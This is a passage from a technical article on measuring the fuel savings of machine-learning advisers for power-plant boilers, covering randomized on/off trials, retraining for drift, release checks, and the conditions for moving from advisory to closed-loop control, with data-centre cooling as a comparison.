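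The "off" hours may also have been unusually bad. Units 1 and 2 already had the combustion optimizer during that year, and most of its early problems occurred in 2005. If operators switched it off when a boiler was running poorly, the comparison would make the optimizer look better than it was.

Other changes between the two periods probably hid some of the benefit. The heating value of Baldwin's coal declined between 2004 and 2007, which tends to raise the heat rate, and the adjustment does not account for fuel. The plant's preference for lower NOx over fuel economy also affected the result. NOx fell by 12% to 14%, far more than the 5% target. James and colleagues argue that the plant could have met its 1.5% heat-rate target with different priorities. Their argument assumes that the plant could have traded its NOx reduction for fuel savings at a favourable rate, which nobody tested.

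National data show how a comparison between years can mislead. *State Guidelines for Greenhouse Gas Emissions from Existing Electric Utility Generating Units* (2018), a letter from a research committee of the American Society of Mechanical Engineers, lists average heat rates for US coal units from two federal agencies. Between 2005 and 2007, the Environmental Protection Agency's figure fell by 0.35%, about as much as Baldwin's measured average, while the Energy Information Administration's figure hardly changed. The two figures differ partly because the second subtracts the electricity that plants use themselves. Baldwin therefore did better than the average plant according to the second data set, but only kept up with it according to the first.

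NeuCo made the optimizers and wrote the report. It paid 55% of the project's cost of about $19 million and had to repay the government's share from sales of the products, so it had a strong interest in a good result. The report still discloses the missed target and the measured increase on Unit 3. The data support a small improvement on Units 1 and 2 but don't establish one on Unit 3.

These figures also don't isolate the effect of closed-loop control, because the staff were acting on advice from NeuCo's other products the same year. James and colleagues say this advice probably helped, but that they could not quantify its effect.

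### Vistra's claim for Martin Lake

Vistra's system is closer to a pure adviser. Every 30 minutes, a neural network trained on two years of data recommends settings to the operators at Martin Lake, a coal plant in Texas. *An AI power play*, by McKinsey, the consultancy that helped build the system, reports that the plant ran more than 2% more efficiently after three months, saving $4.5 million a year and 340,000 tons of carbon. Vistra then installed the system on another 67 units, with an average improvement of 1%.

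A gain of 2% is about three times Baldwin's adjusted estimate, so it needs evidence at least as good. But McKinsey gives no baseline period, no correction for load or weather, and no margin of error. Vistra introduced the system in October 2020, so if it compared the next three months with the preceding summer, colder cooling water could account for part of the improvement.

The savings in money and carbon could both come from multiplying the same unverified 2% by the plant's fuel use, so they do not separately support that figure. They are consistent with each other. If $4.5 million is 2% of the fuel bill, the bill is $225 million a year, and if 340,000 tons is 2% of emissions, the plant emits 17 million tons. Coal releases about 0.105 tons of carbon dioxide per million Btu, so the implied fuel price is about $1.39 per million Btu, which is reasonable.

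McKinsey also says the models were at least 99% accurate before they went into use, but the heat rate of a unit at steady load varies so little that always predicting the average could give an error of about 1%. A model can therefore predict the heat rate well without having learned which settings would improve it.

The 1% average across 67 units is a more useful claim than the 2% from Martin Lake, because a company naturally publicizes its best result. But it still comes with no explanation of how it was calculated. Plant managers considering such a system should ask Vistra or McKinsey for the calculation before using either number in a budget.

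### How precisely a plant can measure efficiency

Engineers can measure a boiler's efficiency in two ways. The direct method divides the heat in the steam by the heat in the fuel. The indirect method measures the losses, such as hot exhaust gas and unburned carbon, and subtracts them from 100%. In the Bureau of Energy Efficiency's example of a boiler that is 90% efficient, a 1% relative error in measurement changes the result by 0.9 percentage points with the direct method but by 0.1 points with the indirect method, because the losses are only 10% of the fuel's heat.

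The indirect method is therefore much better for detecting a gain of half a point. It also helps explain a gain, because engineers can see which loss fell. In DeepThermal's 300-megawatt test at Langfang, for example, the carbon in the fly ash fell from 0.56% to 0.38%. If the coal was 20% ash and contained 5,000 kilocalories per kilogram, burning the extra carbon accounted for only about 0.06 points of the reported 0.51-point gain, so most of the gain must have come from elsewhere.

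The Bureau recommends testing for four to eight hours at steady load, much longer than any of DeepThermal's published tests. It also warns that the test leaves out the power used by fans and pumps and the steam used to clean off soot. Advice that improves combustion by running the fans harder could therefore raise boiler efficiency without saving any fuel per unit of electricity sold. The final measure should be the net heat rate, which counts only the electricity that leaves the plant.

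ASME's *Fired Steam Generators* (2014), the American test code for boilers, separates random measurement error, which makes repeated readings differ, from systematic error, which shifts them all in the same direction. If a thermometer always reads two degrees too high, most of that error cancels when engineers compare hours with and without advice. Random error does not cancel in this comparison, but it averages out over many repetitions.

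The comparison can still contain a systematic error if a single probe measures oxygen. Hot gas does not mix evenly in a boiler's ducts, so the oxygen level varies from place to place. An adviser that moves air dampers can change the pattern of gas in the duct, and the probe's reading may then improve only because gas with less oxygen now passes it. In a presentation on the US project to reduce heat rate during load changes, Kody Powell and colleagues describe plans for a grid of ten probes at one location in the Hunter coal plant, with each reading weighted by the flow of gas past the probe.

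Whole-plant tests also correct for the weather. Power Magazine's *How to conduct a plant performance test* explains how engineers convert their results to agreed reference conditions, install temporary instruments for the most important readings, and check that repeated runs agree. Instrument error alone can hide a gain of half a percent. On a 460-megawatt plant, a plant meter accurate to 1% and a test meter accurate to 0.3% can differ by almost 6 megawatts without either being faulty. According to the article, the most common mistake in testing is accepting results that are too good, because people look for errors only when a result disappoints them.

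A full code test is a poor way to evaluate an adviser over time. EPRI notes that plants very rarely run them because they cost so much. ASME's *Overall Plant Performance* (2015) also applies to a plant where all the equipment is clean and fully functional, whereas much of an adviser's value may come from compensating for worn or dirty equipment. The codes are more useful for choosing instruments and corrections than as the procedure for the trial itself.

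Fuel records are cheaper but too imprecise to show whether the advice improved the plant. The letter from ASME cites a study of 210 US coal plants in which carbon dioxide estimates based on fuel records and on stack monitors differed by up to 10.8% for individual plants. The fuel-based estimates had an average error of at least 1.6%, from weighing, sampling and changes in the coal stock.

According to the letter, the average heat rate of US coal units also improved by 1.1% in full-load tests from 2007 to 2016, but worsened by 1.1% over all operation. The committee attributes the worsening to more running at low or changing load, new pollution controls and different fuels. A plant that introduced an adviser while its load was falling could burn more coal per kilowatt-hour even if the advice was good.

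### Switching the advice on and off at random

A plant can avoid most of these problems by dividing its running time into four-hour blocks and having a computer choose at random the blocks in which operators receive advice. In the other blocks, the policy runs in shadow mode and operators set the boiler as they did before. Changes in coal, weather and equipment then affect both kinds of block about equally. The trial should start only after the adviser has passed its safety acceptance tests.

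The choice has to be random because people switch systems on and off for reasons that also affect the heat rate. At Hunter, Powell and colleagues found that in every quarter, NOx was lower when the combustion optimizer was active than when it was inactive. This is encouraging, but they do not say that they chose the active periods at random. The project used NOx because it had no reliable real-time heat-rate reading. A plant with the same difficulty would have to solve it before running a fuel trial.

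The engineers should decide in advance how to correct the heat rate for load, air temperature and condenser pressure, and which blocks to exclude. They should also record NOx, carbon monoxide and steam temperature, since a fuel saving is worth little if it puts the plant over an emissions limit.

The number of blocks needed with advice, and again without it, is approximately

*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ²/δ²,

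where σ is the standard deviation of the corrected heat rate from block to block and δ is the true difference between the two kinds of block. The value 1.96 means that useless advice would show a significant effect, good or bad, in only 5% of trials. The value 0.84 gives the trial 80% power, which is an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of size δ.

If σ is 0.8% and δ is 0.5%, *n* is about 41, so the trial has 82 blocks and takes just under two weeks. The table shows how quickly this changes with other values.

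| True difference | Standard deviation per block | Blocks of each kind | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0% | 0.8% | 11 | 4 |
| 0.5% | 0.4% | 11 | 4 |
| 0.5% | 0.8% | 41 | 14 |
| 0.5% | 1.2% | 91 | 30 |
| 0.3% | 0.8% | 112 | 37 |

The calculation assumes that the unit runs continuously in suitable conditions, that the variation is the same with and without advice, and that the blocks are independent. The 0.8% is also an assumption, so before choosing a length, engineers should divide some past months of data into four-hour blocks and calculate the actual variation after their corrections.

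Neighbouring blocks will often be similar because they share the same coal and weather, so the plant can pair them and randomly choose which of the two has advice. If the correlation within pairs is 0.5, the trial needs only 21 pairs, or one week. With eight-hour shifts, each pair can fit into one shift, so the same operators work with and without advice.

Operators will know when they have advice and may pay more attention to combustion as a result. To separate the effect of this attention from that of the advice, the plant can ask them to review the main settings at the same times in every block, with or without advice. If the heat rate improves equally in both kinds of block, the plant would benefit more from a reminder to review the settings than from the software.

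The trial is cheap, and its main cost is the engineers' time. Running 41 blocks without advice on a 600-megawatt unit forgoes 164 hours of savings, worth about $7,400 at the earlier estimate of $45 an hour.

### When one block affects the next

Advice can continue to affect the plant after it is turned off. If operators lower the oxygen setpoint during an "on" block and leave it there during the next "off" block, the "off" block benefits too. If 0.2 points of a 0.5% gain carry over in this way, the measured difference falls to 0.3%, and the trial needs 37 days instead of 14. Even then, it will underestimate the benefit.

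Operators should therefore return the settings to their standard values at the start of each block without advice, gradually and within the plant's normal limits. The boiler also needs time to respond. Powell and colleagues' model of the plant distinguishes the gas, which changes temperature very quickly, from the metal pipes, which take longer, and the brick lining, which is slowest. Engineers can leave the first hour of each block out of the analysis to exclude most of this adjustment. If the variation in a block's average comes mostly from short-term noise, averaging three of the four hours instead of all four raises the number of blocks needed from 41 to 54 of each kind, and the trial takes 18 days.

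Soot is harder to deal with because it can build up over many hours. If the advice saves fuel now but leaves more soot behind, part of the resulting extra fuel use falls in the next "off" block, and the trial overestimates the benefit. The plant can check for this by comparing "off" blocks that follow advice with those that follow another "off" block. It can also use blocks of several days, but the trial would then need to be much longer to include enough of them.

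Switching the adviser off doesn't undo what operators have learned from it. If it has taught them that the boiler runs well with less oxygen, they may keep running it that way during the "off" blocks. The difference between the "on" and "off" blocks would then shrink during the trial, even though the plant is still benefiting. A slow improvement in the "off" blocks would be consistent with learning, but it could also come from better coal or cooler weather. A similar unit that has never had the adviser would help to distinguish these causes, provided that operators don't move between the two units.

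### Offering advice and following it

A randomized trial measures the effect of offering advice, because it randomizes only whether the screen shows the advice. If operators ignore some of it, the effect of following the advice is larger than the effect of offering it. DeepThermal's tests come closer to measuring the effect of following, since operators adjusted the boiler according to its recommendations throughout. A plant whose operators follow less of the advice would probably gain less.

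Comparing blocks in which operators followed the advice with blocks in which they rejected it gives a wrong estimate of the advice's effect. In an invented example, the boiler runs smoothly in 60% of blocks and has difficulty in the other 40%. Operators follow the advice only when the boiler is running smoothly, and following it reduces the heat rate by 0.5%.

| Boiler condition | Share of blocks | Heat rate without an offer of advice | Heat rate when offered advice |
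|---|---|---|---|
| Smooth | 60% | 9,970 | 9,920 (followed) |
| Difficult | 40% | 10,045 | 10,045 (rejected) |
| Average | | 10,000 | 9,970 |

Among the blocks with advice, the heat rate is about 1.2% lower when operators follow it than when they reject it, but this is mostly because operators reject advice when the boiler is already running badly. Comparing all blocks with advice to all blocks without it avoids this bias and shows that offering advice lowers the heat rate by 0.3%. Dividing this by 0.6, the share of blocks with advice in which operators followed it, gives a 0.5% reduction from following the advice.

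The division is valid only if the offer has no effect on blocks in which operators reject the advice. That assumption fails if the screen distracts them, or if it makes them look more closely at the boiler and find their own improvements. It also fails if they carry out half of a linked set of moves in a block that the engineers count as rejected. The result applies to the kinds of block in which operators followed the advice, and the effect of following it in the difficult ones may be different.

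The effect of offering advice is the right figure for deciding whether to keep the adviser, because it includes how operators actually respond. The effect of following the advice is more useful for deciding what to improve. If offering advice saves little but following it saves a lot, the plant should find out why operators reject it. If following it also saves nothing, the policy needs work.

### Advice about rare faults

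Four-hour blocks can't measure the value of advice that matters only a few times a year. In February 2007, software at Baldwin detected that a fan was drawing more current than expected, and engineers traced this to a large hole in an air duct. In another case, it alerted staff that the soot-cleaning system had hardly run for eight hours in part of the boiler. A faulty temperature sensor had stopped it, and operators had overlooked the alarm. James and colleagues think the problem could have forced the unit to reduce its output or even shut down.

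The benefit of such an alert is the hourly cost of the fault multiplied by how many hours sooner the plant found it. James and colleagues point out that the number of hours is usually unknown. To estimate it, the plant can record whether staff already knew about each fault when the alert appeared, and have an engineer estimate when the next routine inspection would have found it. The plant shouldn't withhold warnings at random to measure it. It should report these estimates separately from the measured fuel saving, because one avoided shutdown could be worth more than months of better combustion, and a combined figure would hide whether the recommended settings save any fuel.

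## Retraining, and deciding whether the system may act on its own

A policy that saves fuel during its trial can give poor advice a year later because the plant has changed since the policy was trained. Engineers call this loss of accuracy "drift".

Wear is one reason a policy may need retraining. Luo and colleagues describe how chillers lose capacity over months or years as scale and dirt coat their heat exchangers, then recover at once when someone cleans them. Mills, dampers and boiler tubes also change with use, so a damper position that gave a burner enough air last spring may give it too little now.

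Fuel and load patterns change too. Baldwin bought coal from several distant suppliers, and its quality varied even between shipments from the same supplier. A policy that takes the coal's chemistry as an input can adjust for this, but only within the range of coals in its training records. Baldwin's three units also ran mostly at high load, so a policy trained on their records would have little data on daily load changes if the grid later needed them.

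Correctly repairing a sensor can make a learned system's previously good advice wrong. In one of the buildings that Luo and colleagues studied, a chiller's own thermometer read 2°F higher than the one in the shared pipe, where the water was supposed to be no warmer than 45°F. The learned system set the chiller to 47°F, which kept the water in the pipe at the limit. If a technician had then recalibrated the chiller's thermometer, the same setpoint would have put the water 2°F over the limit.

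### How often to retrain

James and colleagues write that drift at Baldwin could make a model obsolete within weeks, so NeuCo's software retrained its models every night. It kept competing pools of models and used a "committee" of those that best predicted the latest data. NeuCo also took two equally accurate models of NOx and retrained only one of them nightly. In a seven-day graph, the retrained model followed the measured NOx more closely. This is weak evidence for nightly retraining, because it is one graph from the company that sold the software, and a better prediction of NOx doesn't prove that the settings were better.

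Zhan and colleagues planned a much slower cycle for DeepThermal. They say they can collect new records and fine-tune the policy every few months, but they publish no comparison of old and new versions. What each system retrains helps explain the difference in schedule. NeuCo updated a prediction model, and the engineers' limits on the search still applied. Retraining DeepThermal changes the policy itself, so the plant has to repeat its tests.

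Infrequent retraining can leave operators with outdated advice for months, but the risks of frequent retraining are harder to notice. Suppose an oxygen probe drifts upwards by 0.3 points over a month. A frozen model's predictions get worse, and engineers investigate. A model that retrains every night adapts to the false reading, so its predictions stay accurate and nobody checks the probe. If it trains only on recent weeks, it may also lose accuracy in conditions those weeks didn't include, such as summer cooling water or low load. The plant also can't give each night's version a shadow period before using it.

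Daily retraining doesn't guarantee quick adaptation either. Luo and colleagues retrained every day on all the data collected so far. At one record every five minutes, a day adds 288 records, about 1% of the total after three months. A model trained this way would still mostly reflect the old calibration the day after a sensor repair.

For a policy like DeepThermal's, it makes sense to measure drift daily but retrain only every few months, or after a known change such as a new type of coal. Running a frozen copy of the prediction model beside the current one gives engineers a fixed reference for measuring drift.

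### When the new data come from the advice

Once operators follow the advice, the log contains fewer alternatives to it. Suppose engineers want to estimate how carbon monoxide responds to oxygen at a given load. The uncertainty of the estimated slope is roughly

σ / (*s* × √*n*),

where σ is the noise in the carbon monoxide reading, *s* is the spread of the oxygen settings and *n* is the number of independent records. If operators used to vary oxygen with a spread of 0.3 points and now keep it within 0.05 of the recommended value, the uncertainty is six times larger. The plant needs 36 times as many records for the same precision, so two months of new data are worth less than two days of the old.

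The remaining variation is also less informative, because the policy always responds to the same state in the same way. Luo and colleagues had this problem with data from the buildings' ordinary controllers. They discarded that data, although there was about ten times as much of it as data from their own system, and trained only on their system's data, because their system had tried varied settings. They could not measure how much this helped.

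Their system made 5% of its decisions, about 14 a day, partly at random, choosing among actions that looked promising but uncertain. NeuCo's software experimented more systematically with settings that operators had seldom used. It moved one setting, waited for the boiler to settle, and then either kept the move or tried the other direction. Once it had tested every setting, it moved all of them together in the directions that had helped.

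An adviser can't test every setting without a lot of work from operators. If there are 30 settings and each takes 20 minutes to settle, testing each one once takes ten hours. A plant can instead test a few important settings each month, within limits that engineers have approved. It can also continue to withhold advice during randomly chosen blocks of time after the fuel trial ends. This keeps some of the operators' own choices in the log and lets the plant check whether the advice still saves fuel.

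Overrides provide alternatives too, but the policy can learn the wrong lesson from them. Suppose operators refuse to lower oxygen because a mill is about to go out of service, and the policy has no information about the mill. The log shows only that the boiler burned slightly more fuel at the higher oxygen level, so the refusal counts as an error in training. A bad habit can also count as a correction. If operators refuse every reduction out of habit, low oxygen becomes rare in the log, and because DeepThermal's algorithm penalizes rare combinations, the next version learns to avoid low oxygen too.

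Engineers should train on the setting the boiler actually had, together with the measured result, and keep the recommended value in a separate field. If the policy recommended 2.7% oxygen but the boiler ran at 3.2%, a record pairing the recommended value with the measured carbon monoxide would teach the model that low oxygen is safer than it is. Engineers should not automatically label overrides as right or wrong. Each training record should link to the override record, so that they can see which refusals were based on information unavailable to the policy.

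Engineers must keep some data out of training for testing. Choosing these records at random doesn't work, because successive records are almost identical. Engineers should instead hold back whole weeks, including the most recent ones, and some complete episodes of rare conditions.

### Releasing a new version

A new version needs its own route into the control room, shorter than the original acceptance tests but with the same power to stop it:

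1. **Freeze the package.** Engineers store the policy, its training data, the limits, the list of sensors and the code that prepares the readings under one version number.
2. **Run the frozen test cases.** One set covers behaviour that should never change, such as withholding advice when a sensor fails. Another covers the expected results of particular moves, and engineers revise it when equipment changes.
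3. **Compare it with the old version.** Both versions receive the same recorded states, and engineers examine the largest differences.
4. **Run it in shadow mode.** Operators continue to see the old version's advice until the new one has met the main loads, a load change and a mill change.
5. **Approve it.** The process engineer and the operations manager sign for named operating conditions and tell operators what will look different.
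6. **Release it with a way back.** The old package stays ready, and staff practise restoring it.

For the second step, Luo and colleagues turned their check on whether a model responds to its controls into a score. They collected a few dozen relationships that engineers understood, such as the extra energy used by running too many chillers at low load. For each one, they calculated

|predicted change − expected change| / normal size of the change,

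then averaged the results. If carbon monoxide should rise by 10 parts per million, the model predicts 4 and the normal size is 10, the score for that case is 0.6. The average became the main factor in deciding whether to deploy a new model. The developers sometimes accepted a larger ordinary prediction error in return for a better score.

The third step is easier if engineers plot the policy's advice against plant conditions. Whitney and Melville (2025), in *Toward Trusted Onboard Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, tested a learned controller for a small satellite by plotting its chosen action against battery charge and the speed of the wheels that turn the satellite. Boiler engineers could plot the recommended oxygen level against load and coal moisture for each version of the policy. If the advice at 300 megawatts has changed but the plant has not, they need an explanation before releasing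 the new version.

Going back to an old version can fail if the plant has changed. The old policy may depend on a probe that technicians have since replaced, or use a limit that engineers have since corrected. Staff should run the current frozen tests on the old package before relying on it. They also have to review the settings that operators entered on the new version's advice.

### Signals that should suspend the advice

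Slow drift may never produce one alarming error. Engineers can detect it by adding up small ones. Let *e* be the day's average error in predicting carbon monoxide, measured minus predicted, divided by its normal spread. Each day they update

*S* = max(0, yesterday's *S* + *e* − 0.5),

and suspend the advice when *S* exceeds 5. Suppose the errors on eight successive days are 1.2, 0.8, 1.5, 1.1, 1.4, 0.9, 1.3 and 1.6. No single day looks extreme, but *S* reaches 5.8 on the eighth. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, this rule gives a false alarm about once every two and a half years and detects a lasting shift of one normal spread in about ten days.

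Other signals need no statistics:

| Signal | Response |
|---|---|
| A technician replaces or recalibrates a sensor that the policy uses | Suspend all advice until engineers have compared the new readings with the old |
| The coal is outside the range in the training records | Suspend all advice while that coal is burning |
| The software withholds twice as much advice as usual because the state is unfamiliar | Find out what has changed, and limit the advice to familiar conditions |
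| An unchanged version gives a new answer to a frozen test case | Suspend all advice and restore the stored package |

### Closed-loop control in data centres

The best-known example of a move from advice to direct control is Google's data-centre cooling system. Google made the change because operators found the recommendations too laborious to carry out. The table compares the system's results with those of three other learned controllers.

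| Site | Time under learned control | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google data centres | Nine months of published results | Past performance | 12% improvement at launch, about 30% after nine months |
| A university and a mixed-use building | Two trials of three months, on alternate days | Ordinary control on the other days | 9% and 13% less energy |
| Two server rooms in China | More than 2,000 hours | Ordinary control on other dates | 14% to 21% less cooling energy relative to server energy |
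| A research factory in Germany | Three days | Fixed rules for three days | Slightly higher cost and poorer temperature control |

Direct control clearly removed the operators' work at Google, but the company's results don't show that it saved more energy than giving advice. According to *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026), Google's advisory system reportedly saved 40%, a figure later researchers criticized for its lack of peer review and reproducibility. The same researchers documented a 17.9% cost reduction from predictive control at Google. The two figures can't be used to rank the methods because they have different baselines.

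Gamble and Gao list eight safeguards for Google's system. It drops low-confidence actions and checks the rest against limits before sending them, and the local control system then checks them again. Software monitors the limits continuously, keeps the cloud system and the equipment in constant contact, and switches smoothly to a neutral state after a violation. Ordinary rules serve as a backup, and operators can take over at any time. Gamble and Gao attribute the rise in energy savings from 12% to 30% to more training data, but a comparison with past performance can't separate the effect of learning from changes in software or weather.

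The trials by Luo and colleagues are better evidence, because the two controllers ran on alternating days and so had similar weather. The developers excluded the two hours after each handover and compared only hours with similar temperature and load. The learned system broke limits about as often as the ordinary controller. If it exceeded a limit by too much, or found no permitted action, control returned automatically to the ordinary controller, and a person had to switch the learned system back on.

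The Chinese deployment is the one most closely related to DeepThermal. Before giving the policy control, Zhan and colleagues inspected its outputs without applying them. They then ran it on four cooling units for 14 days, followed by 14 days of ordinary control, and found that the units used less energy under the policy at every server load. The largest savings, 20% and 21%, came from autumn tests of all the units, which lasted only 55 and 24 hours and were compared with a baseline from two days in May. The cooling units in the two rooms used about 11 kilowatts less, or roughly 1% of the servers' consumption. The policy ran for 2,000 hours without a temperature violation, which is more impressive than the size of the saving.

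The policy that Lademann and colleagues tested in Germany lost its simulated advantage on the real network. In both settings, it left one of the two engines off permanently and kept switching the heat store between charging and discharging, without making use of changing electricity prices. They attribute this behaviour to the lack of forecasts, the weighting of the reward and too little weight on future rewards. *Supplementary Material Real-World Benchmarking of Control Strategies in an Industrial Energy System* provides 16 months of the factory's data, which other developers can use to test their controllers.

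A person reviewing the policy's actions might well have questioned the idle engine. The policy acted every three minutes, so nobody could sensibly have approved all 480 decisions a day, but reviewing a sample before giving the policy control would have been enough to find this pattern.

### What is different about a boiler

Baldwin's combustion optimizer shows that large boilers can run with closed-loop optimization for years, but it used regression models and a search rather than a learned policy. DeepThermal has no published closed-loop results, so the evidence for giving an offline-trained policy control of a boiler comes mostly from cooling systems.

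The most important difference between the data centre and a boiler is how quickly a mistake becomes dangerous. A server room usually warms over minutes, while furnace pressure can reach its trip limit within seconds. Some of the data centre's safeguards are too slow for a boiler that is changing load. Zhan and colleagues smoothed each command by averaging it with the previous four, so at five-minute steps a new setting took 20 minutes to have its full effect. In that time, the load on a boiler ramping at 5 megawatts a minute changes by 100 megawatts.

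The data centre's operator could also divide the server room, handing four cooling units to the learned policy while keeping the others under ordinary control, but all of a boiler's burners share one furnace. Sensors can measure the temperature of a cold aisle directly, whereas parts of a furnace are too hot for them. Some boiler problems are also hard to reverse. At Baldwin, engineers added fixed rules to respond when molten ash began to flow poorly out of the cyclone burners, before the problem became irreversible.

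Differences in the number of controls or the percentage saved matter much less. A server room with 11 cooling units has 22 controls, not far below DeepThermal's 30 to 50. Saving a small percentage of a boiler's fuel can also be worth more than saving a large percentage of a fan's electricity.

### When to close the loop

Closed-loop control can adjust to changing conditions every few minutes, works the same way on every shift and saves operators from making hundreds of entries. It also produces cleaner training data, because the system carries out every permitted action. These advantages are greatest for small, frequent adjustments, which people do badly and find tedious.

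The main reason to keep the system advisory is that its mistakes take effect more slowly. Suppose a faulty version lowers oxygen by 0.1 percentage points at each update. In closed loop, with an update every five minutes, oxygen falls from 3.2% to 2.6% in half an hour. An operator who makes one step every ten minutes takes an hour to reach the same level and can refuse at any point. Operators also keep more of their skill, and they remain clearly responsible for each change as long as they check the advice.

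Whitney and Melville propose a gradual route for satellites, in which people first approve each action and later approve whole types of action in advance. They have not yet tried either stage. A power plant could use the same approach and close the loop for one small group of settings at a time, if the group meets these conditions:

- **The worst permitted command is safe.** The DCS limits the system to small biases, and engineers have tested the extremes of those limits. Five settings have 32 combinations of highest and lowest values, which is a manageable number to test in a good simulator, with the most important ones repeated on the boiler. Thirty settings have far too many.
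- **The advice has survived change.** Its predictions have stayed accurate through at least one change of coal, one retraining and the full range of loads for which the system will have control.
- **The plant can do without it.** The return to ordinary control works during a load change, and operators can still run the unit well afterwards.
- **Closing the loop adds something.** In randomly chosen blocks, closed-loop control saves more fuel than advice does, or saves the same amount with much less work.

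The first condition matters most because it doesn't depend on the policy being right. If engineers can't meet it for a setting, that setting should stay in advisory mode, however good the policy's record is. A retrained policy should also go back to advisory mode for a while, since the record that justified letting the system act on its own belongs to the old version.
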